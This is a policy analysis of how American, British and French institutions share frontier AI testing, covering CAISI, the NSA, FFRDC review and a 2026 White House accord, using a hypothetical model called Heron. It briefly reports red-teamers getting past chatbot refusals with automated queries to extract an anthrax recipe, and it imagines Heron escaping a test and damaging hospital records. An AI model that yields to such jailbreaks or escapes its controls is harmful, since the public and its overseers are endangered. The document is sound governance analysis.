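| FFRDC proposal | The developer, which gives the government access | NSA, with an FFRDC checking its work | Federal agencies decide which models are covered | NIST, but only the criteria for trusted partners |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer, with a hired auditor checking its controls | The developer and a committee of its board | Nobody has to |

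### CAISI as convener

CAISI set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA and the CDAO), the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

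The taskforce members planned to develop tests together, assess risks jointly and hold red-teaming exercises. Their work includes nuclear, chemical and biological threats, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Ten national laboratories joined at the start, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). They include the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and others such as Argonne and Brookhaven that mostly do open science.

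The taskforce could give CAISI access to experts it can't afford to employ. If Heron, the imaginary model, produced instructions for growing a pathogen, CAISI could ask a biologist at the National Institutes of Health whether they would work. But she would still have her regular job, and her agency would decide how much time she could spend on Heron.

The Energy and Commerce departments divided some of the work in the summer of 2024. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding*, Commerce leads negotiations with developers on behalf of both departments for access to models, so Heron's developer would need to make only one deal. The Energy Department leads all tests for nuclear and radiological threats. Commerce leads unclassified tests for most other dangers, including hacking, autonomy and loss of control.

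This is one of the few federal documents to list loss of control as something to test for in commercial models. But it only describes what the departments intend to do, and the mandate Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025 doesn't mention loss of control.

The division is less clear for chemical and biological threats. Commerce is to "lead" the unclassified tests, while the Energy Department is to "perform" both classified and unclassified ones. If a biologist at Livermore and a tester at CAISI disagreed about how dangerous Heron was, their departments' coordinators could discuss the dispute, but the agreement has no procedure for settling it.

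CAISI might not learn what the laboratories found, because the Energy Department can brief Commerce staff on classified results only if they have security clearances and a need to know. CAISI could negotiate access to Heron, give the model to a laboratory and learn only that the test had ended.

The agreement is also easy to abandon. It isn't legally binding, it provides no money, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. Otherwise, it lasts until August 2029. The departments promised to publicize their partnership but didn't commit to publishing their findings.

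In August 2026, NIST signed another agreement with the Energy Department, this time with its Office of Science, on using AI rather than checking it. NIST joined the Genesis Mission to work on subjects such as biotechnology, quantum science and new materials. It is contributing two projects with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several FFRDCs. One is meant to increase drone production tenfold in two years, and the other to develop AI agents that detect cyberattacks and repair the damage.

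NIST's announcement of the agreement doesn't mention testing frontier models. If anything, the agreement makes NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a little more like the laboratories, because it now also has a part in a program that depends on AI succeeding.

There is little public evidence of joint testing. When CAISI announced its new developer agreements in May 2026, NIST said that evaluators from across the government "may participate" in its tests, but it didn't name any test in which they had. The NNSA's work with Anthropic is well documented, but CAISI had no announced role in it. The agencies may have run joint tests in secret, and CAISI would need the most help in classified settings.

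The clearest joint product of CAISI, the NSA and CISA is their October 2026 guidance on agents that escape their controls, which a group in NIST's consortium of outside organizations also commented on, according to ExecutiveGov. The guidance shows that the three can agree on a public text. They would find it harder to agree on whether a particular company's model is dangerous, because the company would object and some of the evidence might be secret.

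### Britain's civilian institute

Britain put its AI Security Institute in a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and hired some of the staff from its intelligence agencies. The institute therefore doesn't depend entirely on other agencies for security expertise.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts at the British institute tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it gave them a recipe. The institute's red team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The testers share these findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

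The institute has no regulatory power, so it can't make the company fix anything. Its influence comes from being useful to developers and from what it publishes. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its results six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The institute's main partner in cyber defense is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the new focus on security would build on the NCSC's expertise, according to Startups Magazine. The institute also formed a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the Defence Ministry's science laboratory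 as another partner.

The institute and the NCSC also belong to the Laboratory for AI Security Research, along with GCHQ itself and several universities. Sims puts the laboratory's initial government funding at £8.22 million. The government doesn't appear to have published a detailed division of labor between the institute and the NCSC, so it's hard to tell which would lead if a model proved unusually good at attacking British networks.

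Much of the cooperation seems to depend on people who have worked in both civilian and security agencies. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen the institute's links with the intelligence agencies. Those links could help the institute obtain secret information about real attackers, but they might also make it more secretive or narrow its interests to hacking and weapons.

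The AI Security Institute still lists alignment, the control of misbehaving systems, and AI's influence on people's opinions among its research subjects, none of which the NSA's hacking benchmark covers.

Secrecy is a bigger concern. The New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders can judge the reports it releases, but they can't tell whether it held back the most worrying ones.

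The AI Security Institute depends on what developers choose to reveal, and accounts also differ on how much it can see. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their best models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods in confidence but withhold training details.

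### How the three institutes compare

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute | INESIA (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Commerce Department | Science ministry | Economy ministry directorate and the prime minister's defense secretariat |
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | £66 million, or about $88 million | No separate public figure |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | No separate public figure |
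| Published output | Guidance, and model assessments until the 2026 halt | Model assessments, research and free testing software | Work plan for 2026 and 2027 |

The British institute's budget is currently £66 million a year. Newspapers often give it as £360 million and compare that with CAISI's $10 million, which is misleading because £360 million would last the institute more than five years at its current rate. Even if Congress approved CAISI's full requested increase for 2027, the British institute would still have more than three times as much each year.

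The British institute can also pay staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000), which is more than most of CAISI's proposed research posts would pay. This maximum is still far below the multimillion-dollar packages that some of the British testers gave up.

Hiring from AI companies can create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion, so avoiding the conflict probably cost him a lot of money.

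### France's shared institute

France launched INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in February 2025. It coordinates work by four existing bodies, which LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) names as ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science institute; LNE, a measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a team that provides technical advice to digital regulators.

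The economy ministry's directorate for business steers INESIA jointly with the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security. The SGDSN also oversees ANSSI, one of the bodies that do INESIA's work, so it probably has more influence than its half of the steering role suggests.

That influence may grow. In October 2026 President Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire defense council to AI, treating it as a strategic subject like space and nuclear technology. The SGDSN prepares these councils, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*.

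One of the 11 projects in INESIA's plan for 2026 and 2027 will give evaluation tools to at least 16 French regulators that enforce the EU's AI Act. INESIA's work could therefore inform the regulators' binding decisions, which neither CAISI nor the British institute can make. This advantage is smaller for frontier models, because the European Commission, not national regulators, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

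In another project, ANSSI is working with Inria, LNE, licensed testing laboratories and the defense ministry's AI agency to develop ways to check the security of AI products. Outside auditors, probably certified by ANSSI, would eventually run the tests. In August 2026 ANSSI advertised for a contractor to give a second opinion on its planned approach, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). A security agency can evidently invite criticism of its methods and remain responsible for them, but a contractor that ANSSI chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticize it harshly.

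France is further behind on frontier models. LeMagIT notes that for the most serious risks, such as offensive hacking and biological or nuclear weapons, people generally have to rely on what developers say about their own models. INESIA's members plan to choose promising research, compare ways of reducing the risks and build test datasets. The British institute already tests unreleased models for some of these risks, and INESIA doesn't appear to have published anything comparable.

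INESIA's resources are hard to measure because its member bodies hold the money and staff. The 2026 budget gave the whole SGDSN 18 additional posts, according to the Sénat, without showing how many would go to AI. In October Inria began a €13.5 million research program on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). It isn't clear whether that program belongs to INESIA. Even if it does and Inria spends the full amount in one year, that would be less than a quarter of the British institute's annual budget.

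### FFRDCs as a check on the NSA

A security agency could also run the tests while someone else checks its methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for the NSA's secret hacking benchmark. It argues that the NSA director shouldn't both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it, because then nobody with the right expertise could catch a mistake.

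Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to assess the standards. The candidates include centers run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. They also don't depend on money from the developers, because the rules for FFRDCs restrict outside work.

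Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorize it.

An FFRDC would be well placed to find technical errors. Suppose the NSA's benchmark contained 50 hacking tasks and ten of them were impossible because of broken software. Heron might fall just below the threshold for that reason alone. Finding the broken tasks would require knowing the benchmark's contents, so it would take someone with a clearance, such as a specialist at Carnegie Mellon.

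These centers are more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The Defense Department would choose assessors, many of which it already pays, to check one of its own agencies. The proposal counts their existing work with the security agencies as an advantage, and it would save time, but a center that depends on the department for its next contract has a reason to soften its criticism. MITRE is also developing AI agents for cyber defense with NIST, which further complicates its role. Letting NIST or Congress choose the assessors would help.

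According to the proposal, an extra assessor would take a manageable amount of time and money. Whether that is right depends on what the assessor checks. Reviewing the benchmark once a year would cause little delay, but reviewing every model's score would delay each decision about whether a model was covered, and therefore the start of the 30-day window. Developers in a hurry might then skip the voluntary process.

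NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe what an organization does, so a company that supplies drinking water might qualify on that basis, whatever its connections in Washington. Publishing the criteria would be useful even if the benchmark stayed entirely secret, because a rural utility can't apply sensibly for early access to Heron without knowing what the government is looking for.

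### Auditors under the White House accord

Each company that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check whether its safety controls work. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

A government tester would find out whether Heron can break into a power plant, while an auditor would check whether the developer had a monitor that could detect Heron trying, and whether anyone read its alerts. Such audits are worth having after the OpenAI incident, in which staff saw warnings and let the tests continue.

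The companies and administration officials met on December 3 to agree on dates, according to CNA (2026):

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same January date, each will "aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

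The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. Early hiring makes sense if the auditors help write the standards, but then they would later judge rules they had helped create.

The government won't appoint a common auditor, and the accord doesn't specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could keep its promise by hiring a specialist to attack its controls for months, and another could keep it by hiring a firm that mainly reads its paperwork. Each auditor would also be working for the company it was judging, whereas a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) would be working for the government.

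The accord covers a different group of companies from CAISI's agreements. Microsoft agreed to CAISI testing in May but didn't sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but weren't among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. An auditor's findings at Meta might never reach a government tester, since the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

### What sharing costs

Every additional partner can add delay. Under the 2024 agreement between Energy and Commerce, the departments' coordinators and lawyers must negotiate any extra terms needed to protect a company's confidential information. A CAISI tester who wants to use a laboratory's classified computers must also get a clearance and wait in the laboratory's normal queue. If these steps took six weeks, Heron's developer could have released the model before the test began. Hindustan Times reported that David Sacks, then a White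 House AI adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment whichever agency ran it.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that strengthening channels such as CAISI's agreements would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies might prefer a familiar voluntary partner to a new regulator. But he is probably right about speed, because CAISI already has agreements and a taskforce. He also wants clearer rules on when information that companies volunteer could become public. Sharing between agencies makes that harder to determine, because a report that CAISI passes to the NSA and a national laboratory is then subject to different disclosure rules in each of the three places.

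Sharing the work can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose CAISI tests the model Heron for ordinary hacking skills, the NSA runs its secret benchmark, and an auditor approves the developer's controls. Heron then escapes from a test and damages a hospital's records. All three could truthfully say they had done their part, but none had the job of asking whether Heron was safe to run at all.

An agency can also do some of the work without having a say in decisions. CISA belongs to TRAINS and helped write the October guidance, but it was missing from the government's latest AI security project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Hospitals and utilities would normally hear from CISA, so leaving it out could make it harder to warn them about problems found in testing.

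The most serious drawback is that security officials can overrule the civilian partner. CAISI was chairing TRAINS and had agreements with five developers, but neither protected it when the White House told it in June 2026 to stop publishing. The British institute also depends on its government's support, but it has had long-term funding commitments and the backing of the prime minister's office, and it has kept publishing.

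CAISI would be in a stronger position if its agreements with other agencies gave it the right to release its own unclassified findings. The NSA or the Energy Department could still object to a particular passage, such as one describing an unrepaired flaw, but they would have to do so within a fixed time and explain why. CAISI could publish the rest.
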